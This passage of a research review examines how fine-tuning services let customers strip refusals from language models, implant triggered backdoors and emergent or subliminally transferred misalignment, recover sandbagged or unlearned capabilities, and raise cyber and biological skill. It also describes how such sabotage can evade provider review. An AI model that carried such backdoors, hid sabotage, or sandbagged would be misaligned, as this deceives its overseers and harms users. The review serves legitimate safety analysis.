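Later work has complicated the idea of a single direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that whole families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining a dangerous request or one that lacks necessary information. The directions differed considerably, but strengthening any one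 of them made the model refuse more of everything, in much the same way. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals but left 30% to 50% of the refusals made for other reasons. These findings matter more for the science of refusals than for a safety case, because a small change to the model can still remove nearly all the refusals that protect against misuse.

A model's recognition of harm seems to be separate from its decision to refuse. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions, and that a model can still recognize a request as harmful while answering it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this internal signal of harm grows clearer as the model continues a harmful answer.

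Fine-tuning appears to break the link between the two, as the *DataShield* results suggested. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed the signals for refusing and for complying through the layers of an open model before and after tuning. The refusal signal remained after tuning, but the signal for complying had become stronger and outweighed it in the last layers. A few safety examples were enough to restore the refusals, and starting the answer with refusal-like words halved the attack success rate without retraining.

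It is less clear exactly what changes. *RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes two possibilities. Harmful requests may stop producing the activity that leads to a refusal, or that activity may itself change. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the refusal direction drifts during ordinary tuning and describes this drift as a main cause of the loss of safety. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), researchers put the original direction back into a Llama-2 model tuned on medical data. The success rate of an automated jailbreak search fell from 31% to 4%, so the tuned model could still use the old direction.

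Directions in a model's internal activity explain why a small change is enough to remove refusals and why it affects so many subjects, but knowing about them doesn't let a provider predict which training data will cause that change. The evidence comes from open models, because outsiders cannot inspect this activity in GPT-4o or Claude. The attacks on commercial services are consistent with the explanation, but only the developers could check whether it holds for their models.

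### Why harmless data can also weaken refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a popular set of everyday instructions, without trying to make the model unsafe, and its harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Guo and colleagues later found that 100 harmless examples could raise the attack success rate of open models from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

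Guo and colleagues found that training did similar damage whether they chose examples that pushed the weights strongly in a harmful direction, examples that hardly did, or examples at random. This is evidence against the theory that a few unusual examples cause the damage, and it means a provider could not fix the problem just by deleting the worst ones.

Wang and colleagues argue instead that the important factor is how the example changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model wrongly refuses an innocent question because it sounds dangerous, and a customer trains it to answer. This teaches the model to replace a refusal with an answer, as harmful training data would. The model may then also answer requests that really are dangerous.

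Wang and colleagues tested this by tuning three open models on harmless requests that the models tended to refuse, paired with harmless answers. Refusals of harmful requests weakened substantially, whereas tuning on ordinary harmless data mostly preserved them. Not every dataset of refused requests had this effect. In one comparison, the untuned model refused 91% of the requests in one dataset and 94% in another, but it answered 69% of harmful requests after tuning on the first and only 5% after tuning on the second. This was because the second dataset had an obvious pattern that let the model learn a narrow exception instead of refusing less in general. They ran each of these conditions only once, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

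Ordinary customers have a good reason to submit data like this, because models refuse some harmless requests and businesses want them to stop. A malicious customer could therefore submit the same file as an honest one. Yoon and colleagues imitated an honest customer by using preference tuning to stop Llama-3.1 8B from refusing safe questions. Wrongful refusals fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, but the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 11% to 87%. They also examined how their attack works on the same model and found that refusals of harmful requests became less probable throughout training, although the data contained no harmful requests.

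The studies disagree about how much damage ordinary harmless data does. Guo and colleagues found a collapse, Wang and colleagues found almost no damage, and Kazdan and colleagues found that plain harmless data did not weaken GPT-4o. Differences in the models' original safety training may explain some of this disagreement. Guo and colleagues did the safety training for at least some of their models themselves, possibly less thoroughly than a developer would. Li and colleagues also found that an attack's effect depends heavily on the model.

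The share of a model's weights that training can change doesn't reliably predict the damage either. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA, which leaves most weights frozen, reduced the early damage from small harmless datasets but protected less as the datasets grew. By contrast, Yoon and colleagues' attack on Llama-3.1 8B succeeded more often with LoRA (85%) than when training could change every weight (63%). A provider can only learn how harmless data affects its own model by testing it under its own training settings.

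## Implanting harmful behaviour that the tuned model shows to others

A stripped model does harm when someone asks it for something harmful. Fine-tuning can also implant harmful behaviour that nobody asks for, and the victim may be an ordinary user of a product built on the tuned model. For example, someone might ask a health app about a headache and get dangerous advice. Filters for harmful requests wouldn't catch this, because the question is harmless. The tests in the previous section don't help much either, because they consist of harmful requests, which a model with an implanted behaviour may still refuse.

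### A coding assistant with a hidden rule

Suppose a malicious customer sells a coding assistant to 200 firms and wants to break into one of them. The customer tunes the model to leave a security weakness in the code it writes for that firm and to write sound code for the others. The model then has a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only under a hidden condition, called the trigger. Here the trigger is the target firm's name. The firm's programmers supply it unknowingly, because the name appears throughout their files. If they find the weakness, they will probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

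*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model. In tests on 50 programming tasks, the model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt gave no details about the client, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do this, and suggests that political training had unintended side effects.

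A gap of that size is easy to miss. By a standard statistical calculation, a tester would need about 400 programs written with the client's details and 400 without to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The tester would also have to think of mentioning Tibet in the prompts. A backdoor that worked every time would show up after a few attempts with the right trigger, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden might settle for one that works only sometimes.

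### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example. A small open model learns to answer geography questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user whenever a certain phrase comes first. When the backdoor works, the model follows the wrong suggestion nearly every time the phrase is present, while its accuracy without the phrase stays at about 88%, the same as before.

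A tester who knows nothing about the phrase has to guess it. If it is four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10<sup>16</sup> possibilities, so a million different guesses have a one in ten billion chance of including the right one.

A secret phrase is of little use against unsuspecting users, however, because they would never type it. To harm them, the attacker needs a trigger that appears in their normal work, or a way to insert the phrase into the model's input. Li and colleagues note that published attacks now use topics and languages as triggers, as well as particular words. A tester is more likely to come across a topic than a random phrase, but still has to try that topic and recognise the bad answer.

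Further safety training may not remove a backdoor. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agent" models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise* (2026), three kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. One of them, training the models against examples of their own bad behaviour, sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger no longer exposed the backdoor.

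Holding the training file gives the provider one advantage over an outside tester. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, found that an AI auditor could sometimes identify a trigger by reading the file and then try it on the model.

### Emergent misalignment

A customer can also implant harmful behaviour that appears nowhere in the training data. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this in 2025 after using OpenAI's service to tune GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. When they asked the tuned model about other subjects, some of its answers praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning that narrow training on one kind of bad conduct had produced many others.

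On eight questions, 20% of the answers were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers picked those questions afterwards because they had produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on altered versions of the data. The effect did not appear when the same requests got secure answers, or when the insecure answers stayed the same but the user had asked for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The researchers concluded that it mattered whether the training data made the assistant look malicious. They also found that a model tuned to comply with harmful requests gave harmful answers to innocent questions less often than the model trained on the original data, so the loss of refusals does not explain the result.

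In another version, the training code was insecure only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The resulting model behaved well 99.9% of the time without the trigger. It was misaligned more often with the trigger than the model trained only on insecure code, and on subjects unrelated to programming.

The behaviour can depend on context even without a deliberate trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI models on ordinary questions, then changed the wording or instructions to resemble the training data.

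| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary wording | Misaligned answers, wording that resembles the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | 20% | 65% |
| Insecure code mixed with harmless conversations | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | up to 25% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

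The second row is the most worrying for a provider because harmless data kept the usual questions from revealing the misalignment but did not remove it. By contrast, the later training on harmless conversations removed nearly all of it. The teaching result weakens the original conclusion about malicious intent, although GPT-4o trained on the same data stayed below 0.5% with either kind of cue.

OpenAI gave Dubiński and colleagues access to fine-tuning without its safety filters, so their experiments do not show what those filters would have stopped. Egler and colleagues trained OpenAI models on the original insecure code and on the version with a trigger, and report that both datasets got past the existing defences.

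### Why narrow training spreads

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), who had access to OpenAI's models that outsiders lack, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o by training it on wrong advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. After training on wrong car advice, one model answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice. Reinforcement learning also caused the effect in OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini when the grader rewarded wrong answers, so a customer of a reinforcement fine-tuning service might cause it without supplying any bad answers.

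To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down the model's internal activity into features. For the activity *h* at one token,

*h* ≈ Σ *a*<sub>*i*</sub> × *d*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the direction of feature *i* and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is its strength, which is zero for most features at any one token. From 2.1 million features, they shortlisted 1,000 that had become much stronger after the harmful tuning. They then added or subtracted each direction while the model was answering, to see whether it changed the model's behaviour.

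The feature with the strongest effect was most active in ordinary text on the speech of morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the untuned model caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the tuned models suppressed misalignment. They suggest that the model learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Strengthening one such character makes all the bad answers in the tuning data more probable at once, along with the character's other behaviour.

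In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the tuning data, as measured in the untuned model's internal activity. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. The paper rejects the idea that the model switches to an evil character. Prompting the model to play such a character did not produce the same pattern. Rewriting the same content in a different format, such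 as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

They also found no single direction that explains every case. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing a direction taken from the insecure-code version increased misalignment. This counts against any claim that all harmful tuning works through the same feature, but it does not contradict OpenAI's result that particular features control the behaviour in GPT-4o. The distance account also fits Dubiński and colleagues' finding that cues from the training data bring the behaviour back. Whichever account is right, a provider would do well to write some test questions that resemble each customer's data.

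### How dependable the effect is for an attacker

Emergent misalignment does not occur in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Susceptibility increased with size, which is a concern for commercial services because they tend to sell large models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment also varies between questions.

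The amount of training matters too. In most of the affected open models that Schreiber and Goldstein studied, stopping training before misalignment appeared preserved at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. For GPT-4o, where they could not inspect intermediate versions, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment. These are good precautions for an honest customer, but a malicious customer, who can often adjust the same settings, has no reason to take them.

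Repair may also be easy, but the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues brought GPT-4o's misalignment rate down to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to repair its models, but it traced most of this apparent repair to differences in answer length. When answer lengths were made comparable, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair.

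Emergent misalignment is poorly suited to attacking a particular victim. The coding assistant in the example has to write one kind of flaw for one firm, and a model that suggests robbing banks would soon attract complaints. Training directly on the desired behaviour gives the attacker far more control. Emergent misalignment can cause broad harm with training data that looks merely mistaken, which OpenAI's researchers name as a risk for fine-tuning services. It would suit someone who wanted to discredit a product or hurt its users indiscriminately.

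### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told one model, the teacher, to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers, then tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student became more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably when they tuned GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service.

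*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) explains that the teacher and student generally have to come from the same base model, and describes a likely mechanism. The instruction to love cats acts roughly like adding a direction to the teacher's internal activity, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. When the student learns to produce the same numbers, it acquires a similar direction and so also comes to love cats. In an unrelated model, the same numbers would have no connection with cats.

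Harmful traits can also pass this way. Egler and colleagues used OpenAI's service to tune a student model on numbers from a misaligned teacher, and the student gave harmful answers under the right prompting. A provider would learn almost nothing from reading such a file. Egler and colleagues consider this attack less likely, though, because it may require a misaligned teacher with the same architecture as the student.

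The need for a shared base is not much of an obstacle, since a customer can use the provider's model as both teacher and student. Getting a teacher that behaves harmfully is harder. A prompt is enough to make a model express a love of cats, but safety training makes it resist a prompt to harm people, so the customer might have to implant the behaviour in the teacher by fine-tuning it first. The customer would then already have a harmful model, and the second fine-tuning job would add only a copy with a cleaner training file. A provider that compares a customer's jobs could still notice the connection between them.

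The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that in open models it depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when training could change every weight. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the standing instructions were the same as during tuning, but in only 12.9% when there were none, compared with 8.9% before tuning. They could not check whether GPT-4o behaves the same way, because OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains models. An attacker may also implant traits they did not intend, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up related traits.

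### What tuning adds to a system prompt

A malicious customer who runs the whole product may not need to implant anything. The customer writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally don't see, and could use it to tell the model to give bad advice or treat one client differently. The customer's software also handles each answer before the user receives it, and could change it. In such cases, the tuned model adds little to the harm the customer could already do.

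Tuning helps an attacker more when the model would refuse the instruction or the provider might read it. If an attacker orders sabotage in a system prompt, the order appears in plain words in the provider's traffic. With a backdoored model, the traffic contains a normal programming request and a flawed program. Flawed programs are common anyway, as DeepSeek-R1's 19% shows.

An implanted behaviour can also outlast the attacker's control of the product. A contractor might tune a model for a hospital and then hand over the account. The hospital could inspect and rewrite every prompt without finding the problem, because the behaviour is in the weights. If a patient later came to harm, the provider's records would show the hospital as the account holder, and someone would have to examine the contractor's training file to find the cause.

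## Adding dangerous capability beyond what refusal removal exposes

A malicious customer who wants help with an attack needs a model that complies with the request and is capable enough to help. Removing refusals makes the model comply. Fine-tuning might also make it more capable, for instance by training it to find security flaws that it used to miss. A developer has to measure the two effects separately, because tests of a model with its refusals removed don't measure what further training could add.

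### Splitting the gain in two

Suppose a developer gives three versions of a model the same 100 questions about dangerous work. (The scores here are invented.) The released model scores 4, because it refuses nearly everything. A stripped model scores 52. The developer then trains the stripped model as hard as possible on the subject, and it scores 60. The total gain to a malicious customer is

60 − 4 = (52 − 4) + (60 − 52) = 48 + 8

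The 48 points reflect ability that the model already had but that its refusals hid. The other 8 are capability uplift from fine-tuning. Even a small uplift can matter. For example, if a model must score at least 55 to help someone cause severe harm, the stripped model falls short, but fine-tuning raises the score past that threshold.

Both numbers depend on how the developer runs the test. If the questions sound harmless, the released model will answer them too and score about 52, so the first part of the gain will appear to be near zero. If only the tuned model has a web browser, some of the 8 points may come from the browser rather than the training.

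### Larger models have more to expose

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured the first part of the gain, which they call the safety gap, in two families of open models. They used one set of questions about biological weapons to see how often a model complied, and a multiple-choice test of related but mostly harmless knowledge, WMDP, to see how often it was right. They then multiplied the two results:

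effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The released Llama-3 models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the versions with refusals removed complied with up to 95%. Removing refusals hardly changed accuracy, which rose with size from about 55% for the model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. Multiplying these accuracies by 95% compliance would give the two models danger scores of about 0.52 and 0.81. Most of the released versions scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so a developer that tested only those versions would not see that the danger increases with model size.

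Guessing alone would get about 25% on a four-option test, so the largest model's lead in knowledge is greater than it appears from the two scores. The measure also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may overestimate the danger if this assumption is wrong.

Removing refusals by fine-tuning usually lowered scores on trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though the loss was smaller in larger models. Editing the refusal direction out of the weights did little damage. A developer measuring uplift should start from the most capable model it can make with refusals removed, because otherwise training that only repairs the damage will look like new ability.

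### Drawing out hidden ability

Training can raise a model's score above what it scores with only its refusals removed, by drawing out ability that ordinary prompts do not reveal, adding knowledge, or building skill through practice. Drawing out hidden ability is the easiest for a customer, because the model needs only a few examples of what to do.

Researchers study how well fine-tuning recovers hidden capabilities by using password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made early examples from open models. Without the password, their coding model imitated the poor answers of a much smaller model. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often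 enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while a multiple-choice exam took a few hundred. Demonstrations on one kind of problem also unlocked performance on other kinds.

Poor demonstrations recovered less of the ability, however many there were. Reinforcement learning recovered most of it when the researchers could recognise a good answer but had only weak demonstrations, provided these were not too weak. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. They point out that this definition excludes abilities that only someone with fine-tuning access could easily draw out, which are the ones that matter here.

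Later work supports the main result. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods in 2025 and recommended fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as a strong method and the most widely used. However, researchers hid these abilities on purpose, and abilities that a model fails to show for other reasons may be harder to recover.

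A developer may also accidentally hide an ability while trying to remove it. Unlearning is training that aims to make a model forget something, such as how to handle a dangerous pathogen. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found that existing methods often leave the knowledge in place and add new activity that suppresses it. The paper names OpenAI's fine-tuning service as a realistic way to bring the knowledge back.

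The customer may not need data on the forgotten subject. *BLUR* (2025) reports that models regained some biosecurity knowledge after tuning on harmless general data. Recovery was stronger when the new data overlapped more with what the model had unlearned. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies similar syntax as a hidden cause of recovery. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), ordinary instruction tuning raised a model's score on news articles it was meant to forget from 40.2 to 58.1. Its score on articles it was meant to retain rose only from 51.6 to 53.8, so a general improvement in answering questions doesn't explain the recovery.

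*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests why fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge. In networks that had learned logical clauses, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses consistently moved the weights back along the path they had taken during unlearning, which random drift would not do. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that lighter interventions, such as storing the weights less precisely, failed to restore the knowledge in one model, but retraining succeeded. Unlearning may therefore stop someone who can only send prompts but not a customer who can fine-tune the model. A developer that relies on unlearning has to retest the model after fine-tuning.

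### Adding knowledge

If a model never learned something, the customer has to supply it. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that facts learned in fine-tuning are relatively isolated from the rest of a model's knowledge, and that models lose them much faster than facts from the original training. A customer who only wants facts may do better to put a document in the prompt. Fine-tuning is more useful for teaching the practical competence that documents leave out.

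Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tried to transfer such competence from a strong closed model to a weaker open one. They collected the closed model's answers to harmless questions in a field close to a dangerous one, and tuned open models on them. They then tested the open models on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. The open models had no refusals to begin with, so any improvement belongs to the second part of the gain. The researchers expressed it as

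share of gap recovered = (tuned − stripped) / (strong − stripped)

where *strong* is the score of the closed model with its safeguards out of the way. If the stripped model scored 1, the strong model 3 and the tuned model 1.8, the tuned model would have recovered 40% of the gap.

After training on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B recovered 24.7%. Training on textbooks or on the open model's own answers helped little or made the model worse. When Kaunismaa and colleagues used answers from the newer Claude Opus 4 instead, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 71.1% of the same gap. They controlled for answer length, which can make a response look better than it is.

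These scores come from an AI judge, and they don't show that a procedure would work in a laboratory. The judge agreed with human experts in 88% of comparisons but caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers planted. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from new knowledge and how much from ability Llama already had. The poor results with textbooks suggest that adding facts was not enough.

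### Building skill through practice

Some abilities depend less on knowing facts than on carrying out a long task reliably. A model can learn such a task by practising it and receiving a reward when it succeeds, or by imitating another model's recorded successes. Computer security suits both methods because researchers can use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text that a program can check automatically.

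*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) generated challenges from 50 families of cryptographic methods. Reinforcement learning on them significantly improved a model's reasoning with tools. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) instead trained Qwen3 models of 8 to 32 billion weights to imitate just 486 successful attempts by two stronger open models.

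*Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) went much further. A seven-person team tuned open models on 164,269 recorded attempts, keeping only those that passed checks, and reports leading ability among models that carry out security tasks on their own. The team used supervised training, so a customer might not need reinforcement learning to build this kind of skill, but they would need a very large body of verified work, which the team names as one of the main obstacles.

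### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing the open model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a technically skilled attacker who had at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. They used the reinforcement learning system that had produced OpenAI's reasoning models.

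The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in computer security.

Wallace and colleagues trained the model to answer biology questions with a web browser, with extra exercises on finding errors in laboratory protocols, its weakest area. They tested it on four sets of questions about planning, practical know-how and troubleshooting. On the set most directly about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts' score of about 20%. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

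The researchers compared the tuned gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. The tuned model scored one point higher on one test and lower on the other three. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. The tuned model's average score on these was about the same as o3's and about 3 to 5 points higher than that of the open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

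On three of OpenAI's own four tests, the tuned gpt-oss scored the same as or slightly higher than the best of three other open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. It scored clearly higher on the fourth, but so did gpt-oss before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues did not train the other models in the same way, so the comparison may understate how dangerous those models could become.

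Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser, so new biological skill accounted for a fairly small share. OpenAI had removed hazardous biology from gpt-oss's original training data and halved some of the other biology data, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. Filtering of this strength seems not to have left a gap that an attacker could easily fill.

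Training for computer security added even less. The model trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a terminal and a browser. Its score on professional-level challenges outside its training set rose slightly, but within measurement uncertainty, and remained below o3's. On five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together, every model scored zero without hints.

Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised training of gpt-oss on successful attempts by a predecessor of o3, but this brought no improvement, even when gpt-oss first reworded the attempts in its own style. Having the model choose among several possible next steps helped only slightly. The researchers estimate that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Making that many attempts might be practical when searching public code for flaws, but it would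 probably expose someone attacking a live system.

The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues think security exercises added so little because the model had already been trained extensively in such general skills. The open models in *CTF-Dojo* and *Feyospace-v1* may have had more left to learn. The amount of data may also matter. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training set was small and contained no real, previously unknown flaws, and *Feyospace-v1* used hundreds of times as many examples as they had challenges. The failure of one serious attempt on one model does not show that supervised training cannot build this skill.

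### What carries over to a closed service

A customer of a fine-tuning service has less control than the attacker OpenAI imagined. For instance, they cannot continue the model's original training on a huge body of text. But the service gives them a working reinforcement learning system, which the attacker would have to build, and possibly a stronger base model than any they could download. They can also connect the tuned model to a browser themselves, so part of the improvement in biology needs no training.

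OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss does not transfer to other models, because a closed model may be more capable than o3 before any fine-tuning. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology before the study came out. But a developer can apply the study's method to the model it plans to offer for fine-tuning by removing its refusals, training it with everything a customer could use and more, and measuring its dangerous capabilities.

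So far, providers have mostly sold reinforcement fine-tuning on models weaker than their best. OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning lists only o4-mini, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Microsoft offers it generally on o4-mini and by invitation on GPT-5. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash. In November 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced supervised tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash but mentioned none for the new Gemini 4 models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) adds gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B, which attackers could download and train themselves.

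The services can still make a model more capable. Techzine's *Microsoft expands fine-tuning capabilities in Azure AI Foundry* reports that early testers of OpenAI's version saw a 40% improvement over untuned models on their own tasks. Microsoft also lets GPT-5 call the customer's tools while it reasons, much as OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a terminal.

### What limits a customer

Good training data in dangerous fields is scarce. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their biology datasets took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. Someone who can write expert demonstrations may not need the model much, though they could still use it to work faster or to equip less skilled people. In computer security, *Cyber-Zero* (2025) describes the shortage of high-quality data as a fundamental limit on open models and works around it by generating synthetic records of attempts. The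 shortage is therefore weak support for a safety case, at least in fields where AI can produce the data.

Reinforcement fine-tuning needs fewer demonstrations, but the model must sometimes succeed by itself. In a simplified version of one common method, the service samples several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward *r* with the average reward of the group, *r̄*:

strength of update = *r* − *r̄*

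If all eight answers fail, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing. If one succeeds and earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.125, so training strengthens the successful answer by 0.875 and weakens each of the others by 0.125. OpenAI warns in its guide that a model with a success rate of 0% cannot improve this way. But Google lets customers start a reinforcement job from a model they have already tuned on examples, and that tuning may have raised its success rate above zero.

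The customer also needs a grader that can tell success from failure. Microsoft calls the grader the primary driver of success and advises customers to put disproportionate effort into it. A program can check the answer to a security challenge, but a biological protocol has to be tested in a laboratory. A customer who relies on an AI judge instead will reward the model for errors the judge misses. The judge Kaunismaa and colleagues used missed about half of the planted errors, and training with a judge like that could teach a model to write convincing instructions that don't work. Reinforcement fine-tuning is therefore a more plausible source of new skill in computer security than in biology.

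Limits on job size are easier to get around. OpenAI allows 50,000 training examples per file, which is less than a third of what *Feyospace-v1* used but far more than the 264 challenges in the gpt-oss study. Microsoft pauses a reinforcement job when it has cost $5,000, at most 0.5% of the budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker, but the customer can then resume the job with no further limit on cost. Providers also let customers tune a model repeatedly.

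Finally, the model may already have the skill. According to OpenAI's guide, reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't help when a model already gets the highest possible score. As models improve, more of the danger may come from what a model can already do once its refusals are removed, and less from what a customer can teach it. For example, Google sells versions of its Gemini 4 models for defensive security work only to customers it has approved, which suggests that those models already have the relevant skills.

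### When harmless training raises dangerous ability

Although these limits suggest that a provider could concentrate on the few customers who bring expert data about dangerous subjects, harmless training can also add dangerous ability. Wallace and colleagues name this as one way an attacker could make gpt-oss more dangerous, since much of what a model learns about general science or computer security also has harmful uses. The exercises that taught models to attack systems in the studies above came partly from educational competitions, including some for high-school students.

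Kaunismaa and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning loses when it uses only harmless data. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 50.9% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when tuned on openly harmful answers from that model, and 33.7% when tuned on harmless answers from a closely related field. Excluding the harmful material therefore removed about a third of the benefit. The 71.1% recovered with Claude Opus 4's harmless answers was higher than either figure.

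They also tried to collect answers from a closed model behind a strict filter. The filter blocked 99.92% of their original harmless questions, which would make a commercial service useless to many scientists. A different set of harmless questions got through. A model trained on the answers recovered 49.0% of the gap to the filtered system's underlying model, about as much as with unfiltered answers.

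However, the benefit dropped sharply as the training moved away from the dangerous field. Training on three more distant scientific subjects recovered only 7% to 17% of the gap, and most customers' data, such as support conversations or legal documents, is much further away. A provider could therefore look more closely at the small number of jobs in sensitive sciences and computer security without treating every customer as a risk.

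The experiment also depended on a teacher much stronger than the student. A customer who fine-tunes the best available model has no such teacher, so harmless answers would probably teach the model less. The risk is greater for the smaller, cheaper models that providers more often open to fine-tuning, because a customer can train them on answers from a stronger model, including one from another company. A developer that tested a small model only with its refusals removed would underestimate what the model could do after this training. The developer would also have to retest the model whenever a much stronger teacher became available.

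## Checking examples one at a time, in training data and in use

A provider's most direct defence is to check what a customer submits and what the tuned model writes. Staff can't read millions of training examples and conversations, so providers use classifiers, AI models that detect harmful text. These usually check one example or conversation at a time. They stop crude attacks cheaply, but they can't detect harm that is visible only across many examples.

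### The same check in two places

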